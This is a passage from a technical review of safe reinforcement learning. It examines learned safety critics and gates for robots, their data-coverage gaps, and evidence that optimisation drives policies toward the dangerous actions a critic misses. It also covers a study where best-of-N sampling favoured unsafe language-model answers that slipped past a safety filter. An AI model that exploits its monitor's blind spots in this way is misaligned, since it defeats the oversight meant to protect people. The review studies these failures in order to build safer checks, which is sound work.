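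Fujimoto and colleagues used a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop to show how much this feedback matters. Two learners used the same algorithm and the same growing set of records, but only one chose the robot's actions. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, a learner had a million records from a trained expert. It overestimated the value of actions unlike the expert's, so it soon switched to them and failed to learn the task.

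Those critics estimated reward, and their value estimates grew without limit. The safety critic in Recovery RL outputs a value between 0 and 1, so its estimates can't grow that way, but it can still assign a dangerous action a risk near 0.

### A critic trained on cautious data

Safety critics can lack data on task actions because their data often comes from a cautious policy. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem with a robot arm that has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them. The critic is policy-independent and learns together with a safety policy, which picks the action with the highest estimated safety. Both train inside a world model, a network that predicts how a compressed version of the camera images will change after each action.

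In the usual procedure, all of the critic's data come from the safety policy, which may never grasp the bag. The critic learns how far from a spill the safety policy can stay. It gets very few examples of actions such as dragging the bag along the table, which it has to score once the task policy is running.

Nakamura and colleagues therefore generate half of the training runs with the safety policy and half with the task policy. Each run lasts at most eight steps, because the world model's predictions get worse over longer runs. Within a run, the same policy supplies both the action and the next action in the target, so the targets in the task policy's half assume that the task policy continues for at least one more step. This makes the critic partly dependent on the task policy, although a policy-independent critic should not depend on any particular policy.

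They also assume that the task policy stays the same. Mixed data cover that policy's actions, but if it kept learning, its new actions could fall outside the mixture, just as its old ones fell outside the cautious data. Zhang and colleagues, whose critic keeps learning, store many old records so that failures and near-failures stay in the data as the task policy changes.

The method, LatentCBF, also penalizes steep changes in the critic's output, for a reason unrelated to coverage. People label the images only as safe or failed, so a network trained on these labels jumps from one value to the other at the boundary. The critic then gives many different actions almost the same high score until a failure is close. The penalty makes the output fall more gradually, which lets the critic rank actions.

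The gate needs that ranking. (CBF stands for control barrier function, a measure of safety that the gate does not allow to fall too fast.) On the robot, the gate samples 7,600 actions and chooses the one closest to the task policy's proposal among those that satisfy

Q(z, a) − δ ≥ α · (V(z) − δ)

Here z is the compressed state, V(z) is the safety value of the safety policy's action, and δ is a small allowance for error. If V(z) is 0.45, δ is 0.05 and α is 0.85, an action needs a value of at least 0.39. By comparison, a switching gate like the one in Recovery RL scores only the action the task policy proposes.

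In the simulated test, a car uses images to help it steer past two round obstacles. Without a gate, it avoided them in 41% of 100 runs. Both gates raised this to 100% with the smoothing penalty and to 97% without it. With smoothing, the CBF gate changed the steering by an average of 1.1, which is 45% less than the switching gate's 2.0. Without smoothing, the CBF gate's average was 1.3, which is 13% less than the switching gate's 1.5. Much of the difference between these two percentages comes from the switching gate, whose average varied more with smoothing. These comparisons vary the smoothing but not the mix of data.

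Only one experiment tests the effect of the mixed data separately. The arm starts out gripping the closed end of the bag and follows a fixed diagonal lift, which always spills the sweets without a gate. With the mixed-data critic, the CBF gate held back the dangerous part of the motion and slid the bag along the table. With a critic trained only on the safety policy's data, the arm moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials, which is probably two runs, since Nakamura and colleagues plot ten per method.

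The rise in safe task success from 38% to 80% comes from a different test, in which the task policy had learned from 215 human demonstrations, some with a safe grip and some with an unsafe one. Each method had 60 trials, 20 from each of three starting positions.

| Gate | Smoothing penalty | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | Yes | 0% | 62% | 38% |
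| CBF | No | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| CBF | Yes | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three gates prevented every spill, but they differed in how often the robot failed to lift the bag at all. The switching gate used the same mixed-data critic as the full method, and the other CBF gate differed from the full method only in the smoothing penalty. The rise from 38% to 80% is therefore evidence for combining the CBF gate with smoothing. It doesn't show how much the mixed data contributed, so the evidence for mixing data comes from the short lifting test.

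### The same training with different seeds

Coverage can also vary between critics with the same training. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) pre-trained safety policies for two simulated machines, a small drone and a cart that balances a pole. They then froze each safety policy and its critics while a new task policy learned to reach goal positions. Pre-training on the cart lasted two million steps, and episodes could start anywhere, which should help coverage.

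The critics estimate how long the safety policy would need to return the machine to a stable state, and how close the machine would come to failure on the way. On the cart, the safety policy takes over if the estimated time exceeds 70 steps. It gives control back when the estimate for the task policy's proposed action falls to 30 steps.

Four pre-training runs on the cart differed only in their random seeds, and each resulting safety policy gated three new task policies. With one safety policy, the cart made no mistakes in any of the three runs, while with the worst it made more than 25. The gated policies also reached fewer goals, averaging about 70%, compared with 98% for a learner with no gate, partly because some goals were close to the edge of the track.

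Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues then reviewed the cart's failed episodes. In every one, the safety policy was already in control when the mistake happened, so the gate had detected the danger but switched too late. It may switch late partly because, while the task policy is in control, the gate checks the safety policy's action in the current state and doesn't score the task policy's proposal. This avoids relying on estimates for unfamiliar actions, but the gate reacts only after those actions have taken the cart somewhere risky.

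Each safety policy has an ensemble of five critics, which learn from the same records but start from different random weights. Their estimates should agree where data are plentiful, as the two networks' estimates do in the carton example for pulls of up to 3 units. In a typical failed episode, the critics' estimates differed widely just before the mistake. The disagreement also rose and fell as control passed between the two policies. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues explain that the task policy has a different objective, so it leads to states that the safety policy had rarely visited in pre-training. They conclude that the safety policy had too little training in those states, and suggest that the gate could use disagreement as a warning.

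A stricter gate can compensate. With both limits set to 30 steps, the cart made no mistakes with any of the safety policies, but it reached very few of its goals.

A critic can also fail to detect danger. Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded how often the recovery policy was already active when a failure occurred. It was active in at least 95% of failures in the basic block-lifting task, but in none when a surgical robot had to avoid obstacles using camera images. In those failures, the gate had let the task policy's action through every time, even though the critic kept learning during the task and the researchers had balanced the starting positions in its pre-training data to reduce extrapolation errors.

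### Why blocked proposals wander

A task policy's proposals can also drift away from the data without any gain in reward, because the gate can turn different proposals into the same action. When the safety layer cuts a pull on a leaning carton to 2.5 units, proposals of 4, 8 and 40 all produce the same movement, next state and reward.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They study gates that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If u is an action on the boundary of the safe set and n points straight out of the set at u, the gate turns every action u + ζn, with ζ above zero, into u. They prove that the task's value function is then flat along that line:

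Q(x, u + ζn) = Q(x, u)

Many learning algorithms improve a policy by following the slope of its value function, and here the slope is zero. As the policy's network learns about other states, the proposal can still drift from 4 to 8 to 40, with nothing to bring it back. The aliasing is wider when a recovery policy takes over instead, because every rejected proposal in a given state leads to the same recovery behaviour.

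In the systems that Markgraf and colleagues study, a mathematical model defines the safe actions, so a wandering proposal can slow learning but can't cause a failure. A learned critic offers no such protection. A pull of 40 is far outside its data, and the gate blocks the pull only if the extrapolated risk happens to be high. The network that levels off at 6% would let it through. (Reward can also steer proposals towards actions that the critic underrates, which is a separate problem.)

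The most common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. With a weight of 0.1, a proposed pull of 4, which is 1.5 away from the executed action, gets a penalty of 0.1 × 1.5², or about 0.2. A proposed pull of 40 gets a penalty of about 141. This makes the value function slope upwards towards the safe actions again.

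How well this works depends on the task. On a simulated quadrotor holding its position, a penalty with a weight of 2 cut the average number of interventions from 194 to 46 and slightly improved the reward. In a navigation task with obstacles between the start and the goal, the same weight raised interventions from 84 to 97 and lowered the reward. The quadrotor's target position is well inside the safe set, so avoiding the gate also helps with the task. In the navigation task, avoiding the gate conflicts with taking the best route, which runs along the edge of the safe set.

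Other designs make the gate part of the policy and calculate how the correction changes with the proposal. These designs also have aliasing, because moving a proposal further out doesn't change the corrected action. Penalizing the distance between the proposal and the corrected action in the policy's training objective brings proposals back only to the boundary of the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues instead train a second critic to predict the long-run total of the penalties, which can move proposals into the interior. Designs that make the gate part of the policy took roughly 3 to 12 times as long to train as those that treat it as part of the environment.

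Recovery RL pairs each blocked proposal with the outcome of the recovery action. Without this relabelling, the estimated reward for a blocked tug would also be an extrapolation, and it could stay high no matter how often the gate intervened. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed the relabelling in the block-lifting experiment, the robot rarely completed the task.

Relabelling doesn't remove the aliasing, though. In the records, tugs of 8 and 40 both end in a retreat, so the task policy can learn to prefer an allowed action that earns more. Nothing in the records indicates that a tug of 8 is closer to being safe than a tug of 40.

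## Does the policy learn to exploit the critic's errors?

Reward can steer a task policy towards the dangerous actions its critic misses, even if the policy has no information about the critic. Suppose some shortcuts are dangerous but earn more than the safe route. Training makes the shortcuts that the critic blocks rarer, because they earn little, and makes the ones it lets through more common, because they keep their reward. After enough training, most of the dangerous actions the policy still proposes are ones the critic wrongly accepts.

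"Exploit" is the usual word for this, although it wrongly suggests that the policy has a plan. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which covers policies trained in a faulty simulator, traces the problem to the optimizer itself, so it can occur without an adversary.

Even a critic that has plenty of data and misjudges few actions can end up gating a policy that mostly proposes those actions. This problem differs from missing coverage, where the critic is wrong about actions unlike any in its data.

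### From 1% to 65%

Suppose 80% of a policy's initial proposals are safe and earn a reward of 1, while 20% are dangerous and earn 2 if they get through. The gate blocks 95% of the dangerous ones, and a blocked proposal earns 0. So 19% of all proposals are dangerous and blocked, and 1% are dangerous and get through.

Training now maximizes the expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the initial policy. The penalty is 1/β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so a larger β means harder optimization. This problem has an exact solution, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use to predict how robot policies will change in training:

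new share ∝ initial share × exp(β × reward)

With β at 2, the safe proposals get a weight of 0.8 × e², or about 5.91. The blocked ones stay at 0.19 because their reward is 0. The missed ones get 0.01 × e⁴, or about 0.55, which is 8.2% of the total weight of 6.65.

| β | Safe | Dangerous, blocked | Dangerous, executed | Dangerous proposals the gate catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 95% |
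| 2 | 88.9% | 2.9% | 8.2% | 26% |
| 5 | 35.0% | 0.06% | 64.9% | 0.09% |

The critic is the same in every row. It decides correctly on 99% of the initial policy's proposals but on 35% of the proposals at β = 5. An engineer who retested it on the old data would still measure 99%.

Counting interventions would be misleading here. The gate blocks 19% of proposals at first and almost none at the end, as it would if the policy had learned to be careful.

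A better critic delays the drift. Without a gate, dangerous actions would make up 64.9% of executed actions at β = 2, so catching 95% of them delays the drift by about 3 units of β. A critic that catches 99.9% keeps their share to 3.6% at β = 5, but the share reaches 65% at a β of about 8.9. The missed share shrinks in proportion to the critic's error rate, while the weight on it grows exponentially with β. Only a gate with no false acceptances prevents the drift entirely. When Oh and colleagues trained task policies behind a filter with strict guarantees, the system stayed safe throughout training.

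(Real training is messier than the formula. It takes many small steps, it can find actions the initial policy never proposed, and it usually stops well short of the optimum.)

### When the pressure exists, and when it reverses

The policy can exploit the critic's error only if it can reach it. If the initial policy never proposes an unsafe action that the critic misses, that action's share is zero, and multiplying it by an exponential factor leaves it at zero. In practice this protection is weak, because learning policies add random variation to explore, and blocked proposals can move far from where they started.

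The missed action must also have a higher reward than the action it replaces. If the dangerous actions in the example had a reward of 1, like the safe ones, their executed share would never rise above about 1.2%, the level that remains once the blocked proposals disappear. If their reward were 0.5, the share would fall to 0.1% at β = 5.

Luo and colleagues tested this condition on a simulated robot that stacks a red cube on a block, with a decoy cube nearby. Training used a learned critic's scores of the robot's attempts as the reward. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so each decoy stack directly replaced a correct one. Before training, the researchers compared the critic's scores for the two outcomes and predicted which of three cube placements would go wrong. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that placement and eliminated them in the other two.

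For a hard filter, the clearest test of the same condition comes from a language model. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) sampled up to 256 answers to each harmful prompt, discarded those that a safety filter rejected, and returned the remaining answer that a reward model scored highest. With one reward model, the share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with a single sample to 13.4% with 256. With a different reward model, it fell to 6.8%. The answers, filter decisions and safety labels were identical, so the difference came not from the filter's error rate but from how each reward model ranked the unsafe answers the filter had missed against the safe ones.

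The missed actions don't need a higher average reward to be exploited. In a toy problem from the same paper, 39% of candidates were safe and accepted, 1% were unsafe and accepted, and the filter rejected the rest. The accepted unsafe candidates had a lower average score, but their scores varied much more, so they tended to have the highest scores. Picking the top scorer from 8,192 candidates returned an unsafe one 99.96% of the time, while picking an accepted candidate at random did so about 2 to 3% of the time. An engineer who compares average rewards could therefore miss the problem.

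Finally, the failure must not take the reward away. If a missed action fails with probability p, and failure ends the episode before any reward arrives, its expected reward is 2(1 − p) instead of 2. When p is 0.7, the action is worth 0.6, less than a safe action, and at β = 5 its share falls from 1% to 0.17%, so the reward counteracts the critic's error. But when p is 0.3, the action is worth 1.4, more than a safe action, and its share rises to 8.4%.

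A robot loses more reward by failing in a longer episode, because it also loses everything it would have earned later. Suppose a robot that survives this step earns another 9 afterwards. The dangerous action is then worth 11(1 − p), where p is the risk of failure, and the safe one is worth 10, so the break-even risk drops from 50% to about 9%. This discourages the worst shortcuts, but cutting a corner with a 4% chance of a fall still increases the expected reward, and such small risks add up over a route.

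Ending the episode when the robot crashes can also encourage crashing. If the robot loses a point for every second until it reaches the goal, a crash stops the losses, so a policy far from the goal may score higher by crashing.

Whether the policy learns to exploit the critic's errors therefore depends heavily on the task. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains policies behind a frozen gate in a touchdown game where a robot loses immediately if it falls or leaves the field, so a false acceptance that leads to either outcome also loses the game. But a robot that brushes someone's hand while putting down a banana still completes its task.

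### A gate blocks, a gradient gives directions

A policy behind a gate learns about the critic only from the outcomes and rewards that follow the actions it proposes. To find a false acceptance, it has to propose an unsafe action that the critic accepts.

Many safe-learning methods give the policy more than that. They subtract the critic's estimate from the training objective, so that the policy maximizes

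Q_r(s, a) − λ · (Q_c(s, a) − d)

Here Q_r is the estimated reward, Q_c is the critic's estimate of risk or cost, d is the limit, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Methods that differentiate this objective with respect to the action use the critic's gradient to find the small change in the action that lowers its estimate fastest. This is useful if the true risk falls in the same direction, but otherwise the gradient moves the policy toward the critic's error.

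Suppose each extra unit of speed earns 0.1 of reward, and the penalty weight λ is 2. The true risk rises by 5 percentage points per unit of speed, so with a correct critic the slope of the penalized reward is 0.1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0, and the policy doesn't change its speed. A faulty critic estimates the risk at 12% and predicts that it falls by 3 points per unit. The slope is then 0.1 + 2 × 0.03 = 0.16, and the safety penalty pushes the robot to speed up.

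A gate that used the same faulty critic with a 10% threshold would block the current speed but allow any speed at least two-thirds of a unit faster. The policy would still have to find such a speed by trial and error, whereas the gradient leads there directly.

A policy that searches for actions with low estimated costs also favours actions whose costs the critic underestimates, even if the critic's errors average out to zero. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) checked this in simulated control tasks by running the current policy for 100 episodes and comparing its actual costs with the critic's estimates. The critic badly underestimated the costs, and the policy broke its safety limit. They then trained several critics and penalized the policy for their average estimate plus a multiple of their disagreement. This improved compliance with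 the limit but could reduce reward.

In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2025), Gao, Ding and colleagues found consistent underestimates in two other established methods, using 1,000 episodes for each comparison. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) still lists this bias as a reason methods that learn from old records violate their constraints.

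All these critics kept learning, so some of the bias may have come from errors spreading through their own training targets. The experiments also didn't include the same critics as plain gates, so they support the argument about gradients but don't measure how much worse a gradient is than a gate.

SQRL uses its frozen critic as both a gate and a penalty, whereas FAITH separates the two roles. FAITH's task policy learns only from the rewards of gated runs, while the critic's gradients train the correction network and a backup policy.

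That protects the task policy, but the backup policy and the recovery policy in Recovery RL are still optimized toward the critic's lowest estimates. Either can learn to choose an action that the critic wrongly rates as safe. To guard against this on the humanoid, Zhang and colleagues penalized backup actions that strayed from actions the robot had already carried out.

### Telling exploitation from missing coverage

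Little controlled evidence exists on whether a learning policy exploits a frozen safety critic. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 150 systems for checking robot behaviour, from success detectors to safety filters. It describes the question of how far a policy can be optimized against a learned checker as "largely undeveloped" in robotics. All the accuracy figures it collects come from behaviour that nobody had optimized against the checker.

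A policy in training moves both towards higher reward and away from the data the critic was trained on. If false acceptances increase, either change could be the cause. An experiment can separate the two by using a checker whose errors don't depend on training data, or by comparing policies that were trained on different rewards but have moved equally far from the critic's data.

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) took the first approach in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. Their policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, never changed. At each decision it proposed up to 75 short action sequences, and a simulator scored them for safety and progress. The researchers then introduced errors only into that simulator, by adding noise to the predicted object positions or by making the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly.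 The simulator had learned nothing from data, so gaps in training data couldn't explain its errors.

One of the paper's selection rules discards every candidate with a predicted violation, then picks the remaining candidate that makes the most progress. With noisy positions and the same saved situations, the rule chose an unsafe candidate that the simulator had predicted to be safe 95 times when it had 5 candidates and 161 times when it had 75.

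The two counts in this comparison cover different sets of decisions. With 5 candidates, 268 decisions had no candidate that looked safe, and Khattar and colleagues left them out of the count. With 75 candidates, every decision had at least one. The increase is only 66, so the 268 added decisions, which were probably among the more dangerous, could account for much or all of it. Searching until a candidate gets past a faulty critic is a problem, but it isn't quite the same as reward favouring the critic's mistakes.

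A second comparison, based on errors in the simulated arm's response, avoids this problem, although it uses separate runs and a rule that weighs safety against progress. Missed unsafe choices also rose in this comparison, from 17 to 50 when the arm responded too weakly and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly.

The overall effect on safety was milder than these counts suggest. Across all 60 tasks, going from 1 candidate to 75 cut the share of episodes with a violation from 10.3% to 4.5% with a perfect simulator, and to 9.1% with the faulty ones. So the errors wiped out most of the benefit of searching, but on average the search still did no harm. Individual tasks could go much worse. When the robot had to put down a banana and the simulated arm responded too weakly, violations rose from 40% with 5 candidates to 80% with 50, in ten episodes each. The robot completed the task every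 time, so failure never took the reward away. (The researchers picked out this task after seeing the results.)

Luo and colleagues did train the policy, using the second approach. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and a frozen critic scored each attempt from camera images. The critic did well on the usual test, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But when the failed attempt had opened the wrong drawer, the critic scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

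| Reward used in training | Change in successes | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen critic | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| True task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Both rows start from the same policy and average five training runs. The policies trained on the critic moved about as far from the initial policy as policies trained on rewards that didn't cause the problem, so distance alone doesn't explain the extra failures. The policy didn't have to discover a new behavior, because the initial policy already opened the wrong drawer 14% of the time. It learned from the critic's scores alone, without its gradients. On a real robot arm, the policies trained on the critic opened the wrong drawer in 24% of trials, compared with 10% for those trained on true completion.

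This is the best evidence that training a policy can amplify a frozen critic's errors. But the critic here supplied the reward, so the policy gained by raising the critic's score. When a critic only gates actions, allowing or blocking each one, the policy gains nothing from lowering the risk estimate of an action that already passes, so some other reward has to lead it to the critic's errors.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, show that an ordinary accuracy test reveals little about whether a policy will exploit a critic's errors. Their planner samples movements for a simulated robot and favours those that a learned reward model scores highly. On a two-legged running robot, searching harder lowered the true reward from 480 to 262 with the learned model, but raised it from 884 to 980 with a perfect one. Across their tasks, harder search cut the true reward by up to 76%,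 even though the learned models agreed with 75 to 97% of the human or simulated judgments set aside for testing. They prove that harder search helps only while the learned and true scores rise together among the plans the planner currently favours, a condition that test data from other plans can't establish.

The frozen-filter test by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to answering this question, although they weren't trying to answer it. In their braking problem, the reward is highest outside the safe zone, so the new policy should earn more reward when the filter wrongly accepts unsafe actions, yet it almost never left that zone. In a second task, in which a simulated car drives in circles, every run was safe. The braking problem has only two state variables and one action, so a fully trained filter may have had few errors left for the policy to find.

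Zhang and colleagues also trained policies behind a simpler, hand-designed filter that ignores the limit on acceleration. At a cautious setting, 99.95% of runs were safe, but at a looser setting none were, and the policy earned more reward than the best safe controller could. The policy may have learned to exploit the fixed filter, but they don't report how often an untrained policy gets past the looser filter, and a filter that is wrong along the whole boundary would let almost anything through.

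Wan and colleagues propose measuring a checker's error on behaviour from both the first and the last version of a policy. In the example with the shortcuts, this would show the error rate rising from 1% to 65%. It wouldn't identify the cause, because the last version has also moved furthest from the data. To identify the cause, researchers would have to train two policies behind the same frozen critic, giving extra reward for dangerous shortcuts to only one of them. Once both had moved equally far from the data, the researchers would compare how many dangerous actions the critic missed from each policy.

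## What happens in experiments when the critic is frozen?

Robots that learn a new task behind a frozen critic usually fail less often than robots that learn it with no critic. This doesn't show that the critic stayed accurate as the policy changed, because a critic that catches 95% of dangerous actions at first and only 60% by the end still prevents failures throughout training. To detect such a decline, researchers would have to track the critic's mistakes during training, or train the same robot with a critic that keeps learning and compare the results. Most experiments with frozen critics were instead designed to show that a new method is safer than older ones.

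### The 2020 experiments

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on several transfers from an easy pre-training task to a new one. All the robots were simulated.

| Robot | Pre-training | New task | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot | Run at 0.3 metres per second | Run at 0.4 metres per second | Falling over |
| Four-legged robot | Normal foot friction | 25% more foot friction | Falling over |
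| Five-fingered hand | Rotate a cube by a quarter turn | Rotate it by three-eighths of a turn | Dropping the cube |

In the simulation with the two lava pits, the agent fell in about 1% of the time during fine-tuning. The four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time while it learned to run faster, and about three times as often without a safety critic. The hand dropped the cube less often than with any competing method, but an ordinary learner with no critic became better at rotating it.

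Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the hand's weaker performance to excessive caution. This explanation would fit a critic trained on quarter turns and then used to score larger ones. If the critic rejected some safe movements because they were unfamiliar, the hand would drop fewer cubes but also complete fewer rotations.

The ordinary learner had no safety critic in either phase, so these results compare a frozen critic with none. An experiment in an appendix comes closer to testing the effect of freezing. Srinivasan and colleagues trained the four-legged robot with and without what they call online training of the critic. With online training, the robot fell less often during pre-training and earned much more reward during fine-tuning. They attribute this to a less pessimistic critic.

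It isn't clear when this online training took place. According to the text, the comparison covers both phases, but the plot's caption mentions only pre-training. If the critic kept learning during fine-tuning, the extra reward is evidence against freezing. If it learned online only during pre-training, the result shows that a better critic remains more useful after the freeze. The fine-tuning pseudocode never updates the critic, which supports the pre-training reading, but the related-work section mentions an adapting safety layer, which suggests that the critic kept learning. On both readings, the benefit reported for fine-tuning is more reward rather than fewer falls, so the online training seems to have reduced false rejections more than false acceptances.

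Thananjeyan and colleagues ran a clearer test on Object Extraction, their task in which a simulated gripper has to lift a red block out from among other blocks. Tilting any block by 15 degrees or more counts as a failure. Recovery RL normally pre-trains its critic and recovery policy on 20,000 recorded steps, 363 of which show a failure, and keeps updating both while the task policy learns. The robot did much worse without the pre-training, but only somewhat worse when they kept the pre-training and removed the later updates. Even 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance.

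This is evidence that a good start matters more than later updates, at least for this task. It is weaker evidence about the critic, because the updates also changed the recovery policy. The recovery policy was probably the bigger problem, since with updates on, it was already in control in nearly all the failures. The gate had therefore detected the danger, though perhaps too late to avoid it. Thananjeyan and colleagues count a late warning as an error of the recovery policy. If the critic rarely let a dangerous action through, freezing it had little chance to do harm.

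The experiment that removed critic updates used only the version of block lifting without a moving arm, so other tasks might have produced a different result. Updating the critic might matter most in a task like the harder version, where a second arm swings in and out of the workspace. In that version, the recovery policy was in control in 55% of failures when it was a network, and in only 27% when it was a planner. In the other failures, the gate was still passing the task policy's actions.

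The pre-training data also suited the block-lifting task unusually well, because the researchers had steered the gripper towards the same red block it later had to lift. The data therefore included many of the positions that the task policy would reach. A critic trained on one task and frozen for another would not have this advantage.

The reward created an incentive to exploit the critic's mistakes. The robot loses a point at every step until it lifts the block, so toppling a block early, which ends the attempt, can lose fewer points than a slow, careful lift. Freezing the critic still did limited damage, which is mildly reassuring.

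Even so, the performance measure makes the damage hard to interpret. It divides the number of successes plus 1 by the number of failures plus 1. A robot with 99 successes and 4 failures scores 100/5, or 20. The score drops to 10 if either the failures rise to 9 or the successes fall to 49. A lower score for the frozen version could therefore mean that the gate let more dangerous actions through or blocked more safe ones.

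### Checking with a network or with a simulator

The perfect-filter theorem covers a frozen filter that makes no mistakes, and Oh and colleagues tested how close a learned filter can come to that. They trained a filter for a simulated car over two million steps, then froze it and trained new task policies behind it. In one task, the car drives to a goal while avoiding four pillars. In the other, it follows a circle as fast as it can inside a square of walls. Hitting a pillar or crossing a wall is a violation. They trained each method five times, with different random seeds.

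Two filters share the same learned fallback policy. The value-based filter passes an action if a network rates it as safe enough, and otherwise hands control to the fallback policy. The rollout-based filter replaces that rating with a simulation of the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It passes the action only if the simulated car safely slows almost to a stop.

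With the rollout-based filter, the car had no violations in any run of either task. With the value-based filter, it had some, which Oh and colleagues attribute to errors in the network. It still had fewer than with an ordinary learner whose episodes ended at the first violation, or with constrained policy optimization (CPO), which tries to keep the expected number of violations within a set limit. The filtered policies also earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones.

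The rollout-based filter never relies on a critic's estimate, so the absence of violations doesn't show that a frozen critic stays accurate. If the fallback policy brakes badly near a pillar, the simulated car hits the pillar or fails to stop, and the filter rejects the action. An error in the frozen network therefore causes a false rejection, whereas the same error in a value-based filter could cause a false acceptance. The safety comes from the simulator, which has to match the real car closely and run up to 100 steps ahead before every action.

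The value-based filter is the real test of a frozen critic here, and its results look a little better than they should. Oh and colleagues tried several safety thresholds and kept the one with the highest reward and the fewest violations. On a real car, testing the rejected thresholds could have caused more crashes. The violation count also starts when the task policy begins training, so it excludes any crashes during the two million steps that trained the filter. The task policies trained for only 100,000 steps in the goal task and 150,000 in the circling task, which gave them less time to drift.

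The policies also had a limited incentive to exploit the network's errors. The ordinary learner had no filter, but its violations still levelled off during training because each violation ended the episode, and the learner lost all later reward. A policy that would learn to avoid the walls anyway gains little by exploiting a filter's errors. The incentive is stronger in the circling task, where driving faster earns more reward but makes it easier to hit a wall.

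### Training behind the filter or adding it later

If policies learn to exploit a frozen filter during training, a policy trained with the filter in place should be less safe than one given the filter only at deployment. Wu and colleagues compared both kinds of policy in their touchdown game. Their method, S2C, trains the policy with the filter in place from the start.

Two simulated four-legged robots begin at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 metre field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision, where the robot at fault is the one that was moving faster towards the other. In a second version, one robot attacks and the other defends, and the attacker must reach a line before time runs out.

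The researchers trained the filter first. A fallback policy tried to keep the robot safe while a simulated opponent tried to make it fail, and a critic learned from their contests. This should give the critic good coverage of hostile situations, including ones an ordinary opponent would rarely create. The researchers then froze the filter and trained the task policies behind it for 5,000 iterations, with 8,192 simulations running in parallel. At each step, the filter searched for an action that the critic accepted and that was as close as possible to the task policy's proposal. If it found none, the fallback policy took over.

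For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained policies with four other safety methods. One ends the episode at a violation, another subtracts a penalty from the reward, and the other two, CPO and a Lagrangian method, enforce a budget for violations. They trained all of these policies without the filter, then tested each with and without it. The table gives the share of games without a violation, averaged over five seeds.

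| How the policy trained | Even game, no filter | Even game, with filter | Attack and defence, no filter | Attack and defence, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the filter (S2C) | – | 90.0% | – | 87.9% |
| Episode ends at a violation | 84.2% | 87.6% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Penalty for violations | 75.9% | 89.2% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| CPO | 65.3% | 84.3% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Lagrangian budget | 69.1% | 91.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |

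In the even game, S2C was about as safe as the policies that received the filter later. In the attack-and-defence game, it was at least 11 percentage points safer than any of them. Training against a frozen filter, even over 5,000 iterations, therefore did not clearly reduce safety in this comparison.

The comparison doesn't rule out exploitation of the critic's errors, however, because the other policies differed from S2C in more than one way. Their own safety training should have made them propose fewer dangerous actions. But they had not practiced with the filter, which could replace their actions and leave them in positions they had never learned to handle. Wu and colleagues report that these policies repeatedly proposed unsafe actions in some states, so the filter kept intervening. S2C could have learned to exploit some of the critic's errors and still outperformed the other policies,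 because it had also learned to work with the filter's corrections.

The table gives slight evidence that practice matters. In the attack-and-defence game, adding the filter to the policy whose episodes ended at a violation made it no safer and lowered its win rate from 68% to 46%. S2C won about 77% of its games.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison without the extra safety training, although their filter kept learning. They trained one set of task policies behind the filter and another outside it, both on the task reward alone. In the braking problem, the policies trained behind the filter were safe in 100% of runs, compared with 97.5% for the others. For a simulated car driving in circles, the figures were 100% and 98.4%, and the reward was more than twice as high for the policies trained behind the filter.

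This again suggests that training with a filter helps policies more than it hurts them. But Zhang and colleagues suspect that the policies trained without the filter also filled its records with unsafe actions, making the filter harder to train. To isolate the effect of training with a filter, researchers would need to freeze one filter and use it with both sets of policies.

Even with the filter in place throughout, a violation occurred in 10% of S2C's even games and 12% of its attack-and-defence games. These may include false acceptances by the critic, failures of the fallback policy, and violations that no action could have prevented. Wu and colleagues don't separate the three.

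The low violation rates also come from selected policies. For each method, the researchers saved versions of the policy during training and chose the one that scored best against copies of itself. This favours safe versions, because a violation loses the game. If the violation rate had risen from 5% to 15% during training and then fallen back, the reported rate might not show the rise.

A real robot running S2C also played the attack-and-defence game against a human opponent, with ten trials in each role. As an attacker, it reached the line in seven trials and avoided violations in eight. As a defender, it held out for the full time in seven and avoided violations in nine. The human's tactics were new to it, and on average the human reached a higher top speed against S2C than against any other method.

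The strongest competitor, trained with episodes that ended at a violation, avoided violations in 14 of its 20 trials, compared with 17 for S2C. With so few trials, the difference could easily be chance. The competing robots had no filter in these trials, so the results also can't show whether training against the filter weakened it. (CPO's defender had a perfect safety record, but only because it moved passively across the field. It never once stopped the human from scoring.)

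### Frozen and updated critics on the same task

A direct test would train the same robot on the same task to compare a frozen critic, one retrained at intervals, and one that learns continuously. The main experiments in these studies cover only parts of that comparison, including the block-lifting test without updates and the frozen-filter test by Zhang and colleagues.

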